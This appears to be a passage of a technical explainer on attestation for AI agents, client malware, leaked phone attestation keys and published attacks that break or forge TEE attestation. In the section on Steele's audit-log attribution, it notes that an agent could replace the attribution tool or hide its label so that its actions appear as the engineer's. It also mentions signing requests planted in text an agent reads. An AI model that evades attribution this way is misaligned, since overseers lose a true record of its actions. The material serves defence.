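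A batch mode reached 94% of ordinary TLS's throughput by covering many connections with one piece of evidence. But it lets data through before confirming the connections, so a company could discover that its prompts had gone to an impostor but couldn't prevent it. The oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average for confirmation.

The strict mode's overhead would be acceptable for the purchasing agent, since it can send many prompts over one connection after a single check. TLSLatch doesn't repeat that check, however, so later prompts would rely on the original one. The company would also have to turn off two TLS shortcuts, one that resumes an earlier session and one that sends data with the ClientHello. The provider's load balancer would have to pass the connection through without decrypting it, since TLSLatch protects a connection only if it ends inside the confidential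 virtual machine.

### No agreed standard yet

The IETF set up the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group to standardise how to combine TLS with attestation. According to Sardar, it is the first IETF group whose charter calls for formal analysis. In July 2026, the IETF discussion draft *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) was still collecting participants' opinions to build consensus on where the evidence should go. The same month, Ritz and others submitted *SEAT Architecture* (2026), a draft on the overall design.

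The early-attestation draft was still an individual submission in its August revision, not one the group had adopted. The competing draft also still had an individual draft's name in July. A provider that deploys attested TLS today therefore has to choose a design that may differ from the eventual standard, and its customers need client software written for that design.

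## What can an attacker still do from a compromised device?

Even if a protocol ties the server's evidence securely to a connection, software on the laptop still has to check that the two match and withhold the prompt if they don't. The supplier also relies on the laptop, because the laptop's chip signs the orders. An attacker who has compromised the laptop can interfere with both the check and the signing, to an extent that depends on how much of the machine they control.

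| What the attacker controls | What device attestation still guarantees | What the client's pins still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A program in the employee's account | The signing key stays in the chip, and the start-up record is accurate | The agent connects only to the right server, if the program can't change the agent or its pins |
| The operating system, after start-up | The key stays in the chip, and nobody can erase what the chip has already recorded | Nothing, because the attacker can change the check |
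| A leaked attestation key | Nothing, until verifiers reject that key | Nothing, because the attacker owns the client |

### Stealing a key and using it

Suppose a poisoned software package starts a malicious program in the employee's account, with the same rights as the employee's other programs. If the agent keeps its key in an ordinary file, the malicious program can copy the key and send it to the attacker. The attacker can then place orders from any computer until somebody revokes the key, even if the company wipes the laptop. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that AI agents' signing keys are now kept in plain files, environment variables and container memory, where other software can read them.

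A key in protected hardware is much harder to copy. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) points out that such hardware can prevent extraction even by an attacker who has compromised a phone's main operating system. But the malicious program may not need a copy. If the chip accepts its requests, the program can get a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for an order *m* that the attacker wrote. The supplier's check, Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), succeeds because the right key signed the order.

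An attacker who can only use a key on the infected laptop can do less than one who has a copy. The laptop has to be on, online and infected, and the attacker loses access when the company disconnects it. These limits hold only if the signed order includes a fresh nonce from the supplier. Otherwise, the malware could collect signatures for the attacker to use later from another machine. Malware that can read the agent's memory can also use a temporary key, such as Hardt's, elsewhere, but only until its token expires.

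Sambrook and Sovio argue that putting an agent's key in hardware only moves the problem, because once a signing session is open, the hardware can't distinguish a request the operator intended from one that somebody planted in what the agent read. So they put software checks between the agent and the hardware. If the company has approved an exact order beforehand, the software compares the request's hash with that of the approved order. If the agent has worked out the order itself, there is no approved version to compare, so a person has to confirm it. The checks help only if malware can't bypass them to reach the chip.

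An ordinary malicious program can also read the price lists and past orders in the employee's folders without touching the agent. If the pins are in those folders too, the program can probably change them. The company should install the agent and its pins in a location that only an administrator can write to.

### Which program sent the order?

The supplier sees a valid signature from the right laptop and account, but can't tell whether the employee, the agent or another program started the request, because all of them normally act with the same user's rights.

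Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, tackled a friendlier version of this problem on 1 December. Steele wanted the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to show whether an engineer or an agent on the engineer's laptop had made a change. Coding agents make this fairly easy, because they label the programs they start. Claude Code and Codex, for instance, each put a session identifier in an environment variable, a setting that a program passes on to the programs it launches. Steele's demonstration works roughly as follows:

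1. When a program on the laptop needs AWS credentials, it calls a small command-line tool.
2. The tool looks for the agents' labels in its environment.
3. It connects to the company's identity server using a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, which only this signed tool can use.
4. The identity server issues a token that includes the name of the agent and its session, if the tool found any.
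5. AWS copies these details into its log.

Steele's sample log entry includes the agent's name, its session, the laptop's serial number and a note that the evidence came from the environment. A company could also use these details in its access rules, for example to let engineers read certain files themselves but refuse the same request from their agents.

An agent could defeat a simple version of this by replacing the tool with one that gives false answers. Apple's App Attest, which came to Macs this year with macOS 27, lets a server verify that a request came from an unmodified copy of a particular app, but it doesn't prevent manipulation of the tool's input. A malicious agent that hides its label will appear in the log as the engineer. An engineer could presumably also add the label by hand and blame the agent for a mistake. Steele describes the detection as best-effort and engineers'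 laptops as semi-trusted, and intends the design to improve record-keeping rather than lock machines down. An AI wrote the demonstration code, which Steele had not reviewed closely.

App Attest on Macs would let the supplier, or the purchasing agent's publisher, check that an order came through the genuine agent app on a genuine Mac. It would not show either of them who told the app to place the order.

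### When the attacker controls the operating system

Suppose the approved laptop from the toy example with two-digit hashes starts at 8 a.m., and the attacker exploits a flaw in its kernel at 3 p.m. The laptop's register held 33 at the end of start-up and still holds 33, because the laptop hasn't restarted. The TPM signs this value with a fresh nonce, and the laptop passes. The quote is accurate, since the laptop did load the approved kernel at 8 a.m. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, call evidence that stops at start-up "untimely" for this reason, especially on machines that run for a long time between restarts.

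IMA, which measures files after start-up, may preserve a trace of the attack. If the attacker had to run a new program to reach the kernel, IMA normally measured that program first, and the attacker can't remove that entry from the TPM's register before the next restart, even with control of the kernel. An attack that arrives as data, such as a crafted document that an approved program opens, may leave no entry. Once attackers control the kernel, they also control what IMA records from then on.

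The agent must assemble each prompt in readable form before TLS encrypts it, and each reply is decrypted when it arrives. An attacker who controls the operating system can copy both from memory. The attacker can also edit the agent's instructions, its list of permitted tools or the delivery address. Because these are data and not part of the agent program, the program's hash still matches the approved value even if the edits make the agent order bearings for someone else.

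The pins are data as well. In the earlier example, the model provider's key hashes to a94f and the impostor's to 3b08.

| What the attacker changes on the laptop | What the check does | Where the prompt goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finds a94f on both sides and passes | To the provider, after the attacker has read it |
| The stored pin, which now reads 3b08 | Finds 3b08 on both sides and passes | To the impostor, if the attacker also redirects the traffic |
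| The code that makes the comparison | Passes whatever it finds | To the impostor, if the attacker also redirects the traffic |

Server attestation doesn't help here, because the laptop also stores the manufacturer's root key and the reference value 7c1e, and the attacker can replace them in the same way.

The first row shows that a pin protects a connection but not the machine at the end of it. Even when the pin is compared correctly and the encryption holds, an attacker with malware on the device can read the prompt. Replacing the pin therefore gains the attacker little while the malware is running, but a false pin can outlast the malware. If the company removes the malware but leaves the altered list of pins in place, the agent will accept the impostor the next time the attacker can redirect its traffic.

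Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns app makers about the same weakness and advises them to verify a phone's certificates on a separate server, because a compromised phone could make its own check accept anything. The company could likewise check the model provider from a gateway on its own network, where malware on the laptop couldn't change the pin. The malware could still read each prompt before it reached the gateway.

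Some guarantees still hold against this attacker. The private keys stay in the TPM, so the attacker can no longer use them once the laptop is cleaned or disconnected. If the attacker alters the boot loader or the kernel to keep access after a restart, the next start-up record will show the change.

### Checking a laptop while it runs

Keylime, the open-source tool that repeatedly requests new evidence, can detect some attacks after start-up, but only if its sources record them. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists those sources as the start-up logs, the IMA file logs and the TPM registers. According to Keylime's *Threat Model*, the tool can therefore detect the attacks that IMA detects while the system runs.

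In tests of Keylime and IMA that Sasaki and colleagues cite, Ruffin and colleagues found false alarms as well as missed attacks. False alarms can also weaken security, because a company that sees its laptops fail attestation after every update may start to ignore failures.

Wang, a University of Illinois researcher who tested Keylime with IMA, described two causes of missed attacks to the Linux developers who maintain IMA. One is that IMA generally records an unchanged file only once per start-up. Suppose a vulnerable version of the agent program runs in the morning and the company replaces it at noon. If malware runs the old version again that afternoon, IMA adds no new entry, so the verifier can't detect the second run.

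The other cause is scripts. If a user passes a script to an interpreter (the program that carries out the script's instructions), IMA may record only the interpreter. This affects AI agents in particular, because many agents and their tools are Python or JavaScript programs. For example, IMA would have recorded the poisoned release of postmark-mcp only if its policy covered the script files that the interpreter read. Wang suspects that measuring every file a program reads would be unmanageable and far too slow.

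The verifier can also fail. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* reproduces an advisory about a flaw in Keylime's push mode that made the verifier use the same nonce every time. An attacker with full control of a monitored machine could have saved quotes from when the machine was healthy and presented them after the compromise. Repeated checks would not have detected this, because the verifier would have accepted the old quotes each time.

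#### Measuring the kernel itself

Researchers have extended IMA in many ways since 2004, but *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for measuring software inside TEEs on Arm processors, notes that these extensions still depend on a correct kernel and inherit its weaknesses. Thomas and colleagues try to reduce this dependence with LKIM, a tool that re-measures the running kernel by inspecting its main data structures and the paths that execution can take. An attacker may get in through an undiscovered flaw, but has to make a lasting change to the kernel to stay in control, and there are relatively few places to make one.

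Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a game between an attacker and a verifier. The attacker may corrupt parts of the system and repair them before a measurement, and wins if the verifier accepts the machine while it is corrupt. Their design combines LKIM with a TPM, IMA and SELinux, and slowed their test system by about 1.3%. They concluded that it withstood or detected the attacks in their model. The model leaves out some difficult attacks that exploit two shortcomings of the standard components.

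The test system was a gateway that filters email between two networks. It runs a handful of fixed programs, and the design depends on having few parts that matter. An employee's laptop with a browser, dozens of apps and an agent that runs new commands all day is much harder to describe in advance. LKIM is also aimed at attackers who stay on the device, but a thief who wants one price list can leave before the next measurement.

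#### Measuring the agent at each call

PRA-TLS, which Sasaki and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses a narrower question. Suppose that the purchasing agent calls protected code in a TEE to sign its orders. Ordinary attestation covers the code in the TEE, so a malicious program could call the same genuine code and the evidence would still pass. PRA-TLS therefore measures the caller too:

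1. The verifier sends a nonce *n* to the protected code, which passes it to a separate measuring program on the laptop.
2. The measuring program hashes the agent's code to get *h*. It then asks the TPM for a quote that covers the start-up registers and H(*n* || *h*).
3. It also has a small TEE program of its own encrypt *n* with a secret that depends on the processor.
4. The protected code derives its own copy of this secret and compares the results. They match only if both TEE programs are on the same machine.
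5. The verifier checks the quote, recomputes H(*n* || *h*) from the approved hash of the agent, and accepts if the two agree.

The comparison in step 4 stops a cuckoo attack, in which a compromised device presents evidence from a clean laptop as its own. The clean laptop has a different processor and therefore a different secret.

The check makes connecting slower. In the prototype, which ran on a server processor, the median TLS handshake took 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary one. This comparison slightly overstates the slowdown, because PRA-TLS created a new key for each connection, which took about 171 milliseconds, while the ordinary handshake used a ready-made certificate. The extra second would matter little to an agent that keeps one connection open for a day's orders.

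The bigger limitation is the assumption that nobody modifies the kernel after start-up. The kernel controls what the measuring program reads, so an attacker who controls the kernel could presumably present the approved code for hashing and run something else. Sasaki and colleagues also assume that nobody physically moves the TPM to another machine and that the kernel loads no extra modules while it runs. The restriction on modules would be unusual on an employee's laptop. *h* covers the agent's code but not the instructions that the code reads from a file, so PRA-TLS wouldn't detect changes to those instructions.

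### When a phone's attestation key leaks

An attacker with a leaked attestation key can produce the hardware's signature instead of having to work around it. If the employee's agent runs on an Android phone, the supplier may trust a certificate as proof that the phone's key is in protected hardware and that its operating system started normally. The attacker can issue the same kind of certificate for a key in ordinary software, on a modified phone or on a server that simulates a thousand phones.

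The cause usually lies with the phone's manufacturer. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, explains that many manufacturers delivered attestation keys to phones as files. Each file should be encrypted so that only one phone's hardware can open it, but some manufacturers or suppliers used unencrypted files meant only for testing. Anyone who extracts an unencrypted file can use its key elsewhere.

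Many phones also share one attestation key, because a unique key would let every service track the phone. Google (2019) required manufacturers to install such batch keys on phones that shipped with Android 8.0 or later. The verifier therefore can't tell from the key whether it is dealing with a genuine phone or a forgery, and revoking the key makes all the genuine phones that share it fail too.

Google introduced a new revocation system in 2019 because the existing one wasn't flexible enough. Google publishes a list of serial numbers for bad certificates, and a service should check every certificate in a phone's chain against that list. A service that only verifies the signatures will keep accepting a leaked key indefinitely.

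According to Android Developers, Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. Google may wait longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys securely, and it also considers how many phones would stop working. For keys that people trade openly, A-SIT Plus cites community reports of "days to a couple of weeks". These periods start when the leak is discovered, so an attacker who keeps a key private and uses it sparingly may have much longer. This is why leaked keys suit targeted attackers and owners of modified phones better than mass fraud. Services that store a copy of the revocation list add further delay.

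Revoking a device doesn't undo what it has already done. Baskaran and colleagues specify that in Aegon, the system that records what agents do with licensed articles, a revoked phone can't submit new receipts, but receipts the broker has already verified remain valid. A supplier would also have to decide for itself what to do about orders the device placed before it was revoked.

Newer phones avoid most of this. With remote key provisioning, the factory installs no shared attestation key, and the phone obtains short-lived certificates over the internet. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, and Google can revoke phones individually. For older phones, GrapheneOS's *attestation compatibility guide* recommends a form of pinning, in which the service stores a key from a particular phone's hardware and requires it every time. A leaked batch key then no longer lets anyone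 pose as that phone. The service still needs some way to verify that the phone was genuine when it first connected.

A leak matters only to services that check attestation, and few do. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) examined 125,421 Android apps and found that roughly 90% contained no reference to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. The share was no lower among banking apps, and about three quarters of the banking apps that did refer to either one relied on SafetyNet alone, which Google had shut down in January 2025. The apps that *KeyDroid* surveyed requested hardware attestation for only 0.98% of their keys.

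### How quickly the attacker loses access

Repeated attestation and short-lived credentials work together to limit how long a compromised laptop stays useful. Suppose the company checks the laptop every *I* minutes and refuses to renew its token after a failure, and that each token lasts *L* minutes. In the worst case, the attacker takes over just after one check, and the laptop renews its token just before the next. The attacker then has access for up to

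*I* + *L*

minutes. With a check every 10 minutes and one-hour tokens, that is 70 minutes. If the company can also revoke a token early, and suppliers learn of this within *r* minutes, the limit becomes *I* + min(*L*, *r*). With *r* = 2, it falls to 12 minutes.

Revocation can take effect later than it appears to. In ten trials, a researcher at the security company Aikido deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. The keys could keep working for 23 minutes after they disappeared from Google's console, according to PPC Land's *deleted google api keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows*. A five-minute token would have expired long before that, even if nobody had revoked it.

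The formula assumes that the next check detects the attack. If the company checks only the start-up registers, a kernel compromised at 3 p.m. passes every check until the laptop restarts, and the attacker can keep renewing the token. Short token lifetimes then help only against copies of the token on other machines.

A recent attestation result can also rest on older information. MacDonald and Herwig explain that Play Integrity has two modes. The standard mode is faster because it stores some signals on the phone. The classic mode assesses the phone again for each request, which is slower but leaves less time between the check and the action. A supplier might reasonably use the standard mode for stock queries and the classic mode for large orders.

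### Moving the key or the agent into a TEE

A TEE on the laptop can hold both a key and the code that decides when to sign with it. That code can reject orders above a fixed amount or to an unknown address, and malware in the operating system can't change those rules without changing the measurement. But the code receives all its information about an order through the operating system, so the attacker can still submit orders that comply with the rules.

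If the whole agent runs in a confidential virtual machine in the cloud, as in Omega, malware on the laptop can't read the agent's memory, edit its stored instructions or replace the pins it uses for the supplier's server. But the employee still sends requests and reads answers through the laptop, so the malware can alter the requests and falsify the answers.

An attacker can also exploit bugs in the agent's own software, even when it runs in a TEE. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside a confidential virtual machine is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux anywhere else. The TEE keeps out the host machine, but the agent reads web pages and messages from strangers, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in how it processes them gets inside the TEE.

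### Confirming orders on a separate screen

A compromised laptop can display an order for 500 bearings to the company's warehouse while it asks the chip to sign one for 5,000 to another address. The employee can't detect this on the laptop. The supplier could instead send the order to the employee's phone, which displays it, asks for approval and signs

*s* = Sign(*sk*_phone, H(order || *n*))

where *n* is the supplier's nonce. The supplier ships only the order that matches this hash.

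According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this kind of approval can fail in what the person sees, what the device signs or what the service then does. For example, if the phone shows only the supplier's name and the total, the employee may approve a false delivery address, even though the signature covers the address.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that reliable human approval requires a trusted device outside the attacker's control, and that this device must also attest to the keys it generates. Without that attestation, malware on the laptop could enrol its own software key as "the employee's phone". The phone's screen is only as trustworthy as the phone's operating system, but the attacker now has to compromise the phone as well as the laptop. A dedicated device with a small screen and a button runs much less software, but has less room to display an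 order.

Confirmation also makes an agent less useful. An employee who has to approve every routine reorder will probably stop reading the details, so the company may do better to require approval only for new delivery addresses and unusually large amounts. The supplier has to enforce those limits on its own server, because malware could remove them from the laptop.

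## Can the operator of a server forge its attestation?

Unlike an attacker who has to break into the employee's laptop, the operator of the model provider's server already controls the machine. The operator's staff can change the server's operating system and its hypervisor, the program that starts and manages virtual machines, and some of them can open the case. Attestation should protect the purchasing agent's prompts even from these people. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways for an operator to read a confidential virtual machine's memory, or to obtain valid evidence for software that the machine wasn't running.

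### Which attackers the manufacturers count

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets one company run a chip while another secures it and the customer controls the data. In AMD's model of SEV-SNP, a virtual machine has to trust AMD's hardware and firmware, but not the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), device drivers, plug-in devices, the cloud's management software or other customers' virtual machines. The operator can still switch the machine off, so a TEE doesn't guarantee that the service stays available.

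This protection mostly doesn't cover attackers with physical access to the server. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel both exclude side channels and sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip under a microscope, from their threat models. They also exclude physical attacks that need much simpler equipment. Intel (2025) states that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection if that attacker alters memory or replays old contents.

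*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting that operator. Suppose the model provider promises the company that the provider's staff can't read prompts. The chip makers guarantee protection against an administrator who logs in remotely, but not against a technician who opens the server.

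### Why encrypting memory isn't enough

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. Current server chips compute roughly

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

where *k* is a key inside the processor, *a* is the memory address and *m* is the data. This encryption is deterministic: while the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext *c*. Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory can't decrypt it, but can see when a value recurs. Cryptographic software often handles a private key in small pieces, each with few possible values, so the repeats can reveal the whole key.

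The formula also doesn't show whether *m* is current. Suppose the memory holds 5 and the virtual machine sends a 9 to replace it. If the 9 never arrives, the next read returns the old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly to 5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

If the processor's encryption included a counter that changed with every write, identical data would no longer produce identical ciphertext. If the processor also verified the counter, it could reject old data. On PCs, Intel's SGX, a TEE for individual programs, used to vary its encryption at every write, but it covered only 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up such protections so that SGX could cover as much as a terabyte on servers.

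### A device between processor and memory

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham exploited this in Battering RAM, an attack that uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a server and one of its memory modules. The board behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack works on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation, and affects both SGX and SEV-SNP.

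Chuang and colleagues attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers, with an interposer that reads memory traffic without changing it. They built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, though earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. On an Intel server with the attestation status "UpToDate", they extracted the key that Intel had certified for that machine. They could then sign evidence for any SGX or TDX software, on any computer, without using a TEE.

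On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, TEE.fail extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This shows that an attacker can steal an application's secrets there, but the stolen key was not AMD's attestation key. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, did not prevent the attack because the interposer, a device attached to the memory bus, reads the memory traffic directly.

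Intel and AMD don't intend to fix the weaknesses these attacks exploit. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. A fix may not be possible on existing chips. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, and they expect this kind of attack to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

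AMD has made one exception, releasing mitigations for a physical attack that it also considered outside its threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack, which could let someone run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD assigned a bit in the platform information so that a verifier can check for the mitigations.

#### Memory writes that disappear

DDRop, an attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, drops selected memory writes without the processor detecting it. It uses a device whose parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. An attacker who already controls the host's software needs brief physical access once to install the device and can do the rest remotely. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop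 is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

De Meulemeester and colleagues suppressed some of the writes that TDX uses to set up its access tables. This let their own virtual machine access memory that TDX should have kept from it, and they used that access in two ways.

Researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in *t* independent attempts is 1 − 2^−*t*, or more than 99% after seven. They then restored the original memory contents, and the virtual machine's attestation status never changed.

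They also overwrote the launch measurement of their own virtual machine. When the machine requested evidence, TDX signed the measurement of a legitimate workload, even though the machine could have been running any back door.

The debug attack works only in TDX's default setting, not in the stricter one, which Intel (2026) calls cryptographic integrity mode. Intel had recommended this mode in 2025 as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode stops an attacker from tampering with a virtual machine that has a different encryption key, but the attacker can still falsify the measurement of their own virtual machine. DDRop also interferes with SEV-SNP, though the forged evidence came from TDX.

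In October 2025, Intel had already acknowledged a report from the security company Fortanix about a possible attack of this kind, in which an interposer replays memory, and had placed it out of scope as well.

### Attacks that need only software

Researchers at ETH Zurich forged SEV-SNP evidence without touching the memory bus (*Mior*, 2026). An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which a server that runs language models already has.

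SEV-SNP keeps a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security processor on the chip fills in this table when the server starts. The Mior attack lets start-up finish without errors while part of the real table is still uninitialised, and the hypervisor can then rewrite the protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that in all 1,000 attempts, researchers turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine and read and changed its memory. In another test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the security processor signed evidence that described the harmless machine.

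The team tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but couldn't test them because it had no equipment to change their BIOS. Ciphertext hiding didn't stop Mior either.

Mior falls within AMD's threat model, which includes a hostile hypervisor and BIOS. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026, but in November it had not yet sent server makers the accompanying platform firmware, which it planned to do in December. Operators then have to install their server maker's BIOS update.

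Several attacks preceded Mior. In *FABRICKED* (2026), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also interfered with how the security processor sets up the system, which let them forge evidence. *RMPocalypse* describes an attack that compromises the whole ownership table by overwriting eight bytes during start-up. *Staleus* (2026) describes one that makes the security processor and the main processor cores see different memory contents. The Mior team says the flaw it found is separate from Fabricked and from the fix for it. After this many independent flaws in about a year, a client should probably expect more.

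The Skyfall attack leaks data but doesn't forge attestation evidence. A processor cache holds recently used data, and AMD's chips predict where in the cache to look from a short hash of the address. Different addresses can share a hash, so the prediction can point to someone else's data. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google report in *SKYFALL* that a hypervisor can use this to recover a protected virtual machine's state, some of which stays in the cache after the machine fails to start.

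The Skyfall researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they altered the machine's kernel so that it paused at the right moment, which made the demonstration easier than a real theft would be. They say a hypervisor could instead get the timing right with a known technique. AMD lists microcode for Skyfall, also dated 12 August, and planned to deliver platform firmware in November.

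Intel's TEE has software flaws of its own. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) counts more than 200 vulnerabilities in the advisories that Intel and AMD published that month, including critical ones in TDX software. Some fixes were still pending.

### What the laptop sees

In the example, the model provider's approved software has the measurement 7c1e, and the honest server's connection key hashes to a94f. Suppose the operator wants to read prompts, so it generates its own key, which hashes to 3b08.

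| What the laptop checks | Honest server | Evidence signed with an extracted key | Altered machine with an overwritten measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Patch level (at least 22) | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Debug flag | Off | Off | Off |
| Measurement (7c1e expected) | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Report data | a94f | 3b08 | 3b08 |
| Hash of the key on the connection | a94f | 3b08 | 3b08 |
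| Software that really runs | 7c1e | Anything, with or without a TEE | e2d5 |
| Result | Pins a94f | Pins 3b08 | Pins 3b08 |

The laptop cannot see what software the server is really running. All five checks pass, so it encrypts its prompt to the operator's key and sends it.

Tying the evidence more closely to the connection wouldn't help, because the forger chooses the report data and can include any required nonce, key or exporter value. The public log of approved software doesn't help either, since 7c1e is on it. A client that had stored the key a94f earlier would notice that the key had changed, but a client that accepts any new key with good evidence will accept 3b08.

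If the operator switches on debug mode after the check, the evidence the laptop checked was true and the laptop pins the right key, a94f, but the operator can still read the prompt from the server's memory. With Skyfall, the operator might instead obtain the private key that matches a94f and use it in a relay attack.

Forged evidence could also corrupt records that other people rely on. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, open-source software that runs inside a TEE and checks an agent's tool calls against a written policy. It signs a record of what it allowed or blocked, so that an auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's account. An operator with an extracted attestation key could presumably sign records of checks that never took place. Siddique acknowledges that attestation assumes the attacker doesn't physically possess the machine.

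### How far the damage spreads

Someone who extracts an Intel key from one server can use it to forge attestations for any software on any number of computers. One extracted key therefore threatens every service whose clients accept any genuine Intel machine. A stranger with such a key must still redirect the laptop's traffic and get past the check on the provider's name. The provider's own operator can skip both steps, because it already receives the traffic and can get a certificate for the right name.

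The graphics processor's attestation doesn't necessarily limit the damage. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation using evidence from a different computer, while running the work without any TEE protection. This matters for AI services because the model and the prompts pass through the graphics processor. Evidence from two manufacturers is stronger than evidence from one only if there is reliable proof that both chips are in the same server.

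A compromised server can expose more data if it shares a key with other servers. Secret, a blockchain network for private transactions, keeps one master key in the TEE of every validator. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node, which gave them access to the master key and so to the whole network's confidential data. If the model provider gave all its servers the same decryption key, one compromised server would expose every customer's prompts. With separate keys, it would expose only the prompts sent to that server, though the operator might be able to steer more traffic to it.

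Like a stolen certificate key, an extracted attestation key can't decrypt earlier conversations.

### What patches and revocation can repair

A firmware fix protects the company only once its laptops require the patch level that contains it. Suppose the laptops accept level 22 or higher, the fix arrives in level 24, and the honest provider still runs 23. Until the company raises the minimum to 24, a hostile operator can keep using the old firmware. But if the company raises it immediately, its agents lose access to their model until the provider updates.

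The minimum safe level also differs between processors. For the flaw behind Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists a minimum of 28 for EPYC 9004 processors but 5 for the newer 9005 series. A client that required at least level 22 for both would accept a vulnerable 9004 server at level 23 and reject a repaired 9005 server at level 5.

AMD released those fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, and the researchers disclosed the flaw in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Operators and clients who kept up with AMD's updates had several months to prepare. It isn't publicly known whether anyone used the flaw before then, and a patch can't protect prompts that an operator has already read.

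Old firmware on AMD's chips normally can't pose as patched, because the attestation key depends on the firmware version *v* as well as on a secret root seed *S*:

*sk*_AK = KDF(*S*, *v*)

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor, AMD's 7003 series, using software alone. Anyone who has that seed can compute the chip's attestation key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Raising the minimum patch level therefore doesn't help against that chip, and clients have to reject the chip itself.

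As with leaked phone keys, the manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. A passive interposer changes nothing on the server, and the stolen key keeps its "UpToDate" status until it is revoked.

### Proving who owns the machine

An attacker needs physical access to a server to install an interposer. Several designs therefore let a client check which organisation controls a machine, and reject one that anyone could control, even if its processor is genuine.

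Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany devised *TEE Anchor*, which uses the unique chip ID that each server processor has:

1. The owner reads the chip ID from the server's evidence or from the manufacturer's certificate, after checking that the manufacturer signed it.
2. The owner signs its own certificate for that ID and publishes it.
3. The laptop checks the server's evidence in the usual way.
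4. The laptop compares the chip ID in the evidence, or in the manufacturer's certificates, with the ID in the owner's certificate, and can also consult the owner's revocation list.

Suppose the provider's server has chip ID 51, and an attacker extracts the key from another server with ID 88. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to 88. The attacker can copy the owner's certificate for 51, but the IDs on the two certificates don't match, and the owner hasn't signed a certificate for 88. If the owner sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can revoke its certificate for that machine without waiting for the manufacturer.

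In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, which was 36% of the ordinary check's time. On SGX it took about 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5% of the ordinary check's time because that check included a slower call to a remote verifier. Neither delay would matter for the purchasing agent.

Intel, AMD and a group of academic and industry researchers have proposed or built alternatives.

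| Mechanism | How the client learns who controls the server | Where it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The owner signs a certificate for the chip ID | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, which Sakurai could test on Arm only in an emulator |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner signs a statement about Intel's identifier for the platform | SGX and TDX | Ties the client to Intel's tools |
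| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | AMD certifies a signing key for one cloud provider's machines | SEV-SNP | Mainly for cloud providers that register with AMD |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | A TPM outside the TEE links it to a key that the cloud provider has certified | Confidential virtual machines on hosts with a TPM | Slower, and adds the TPM's own weaknesses |

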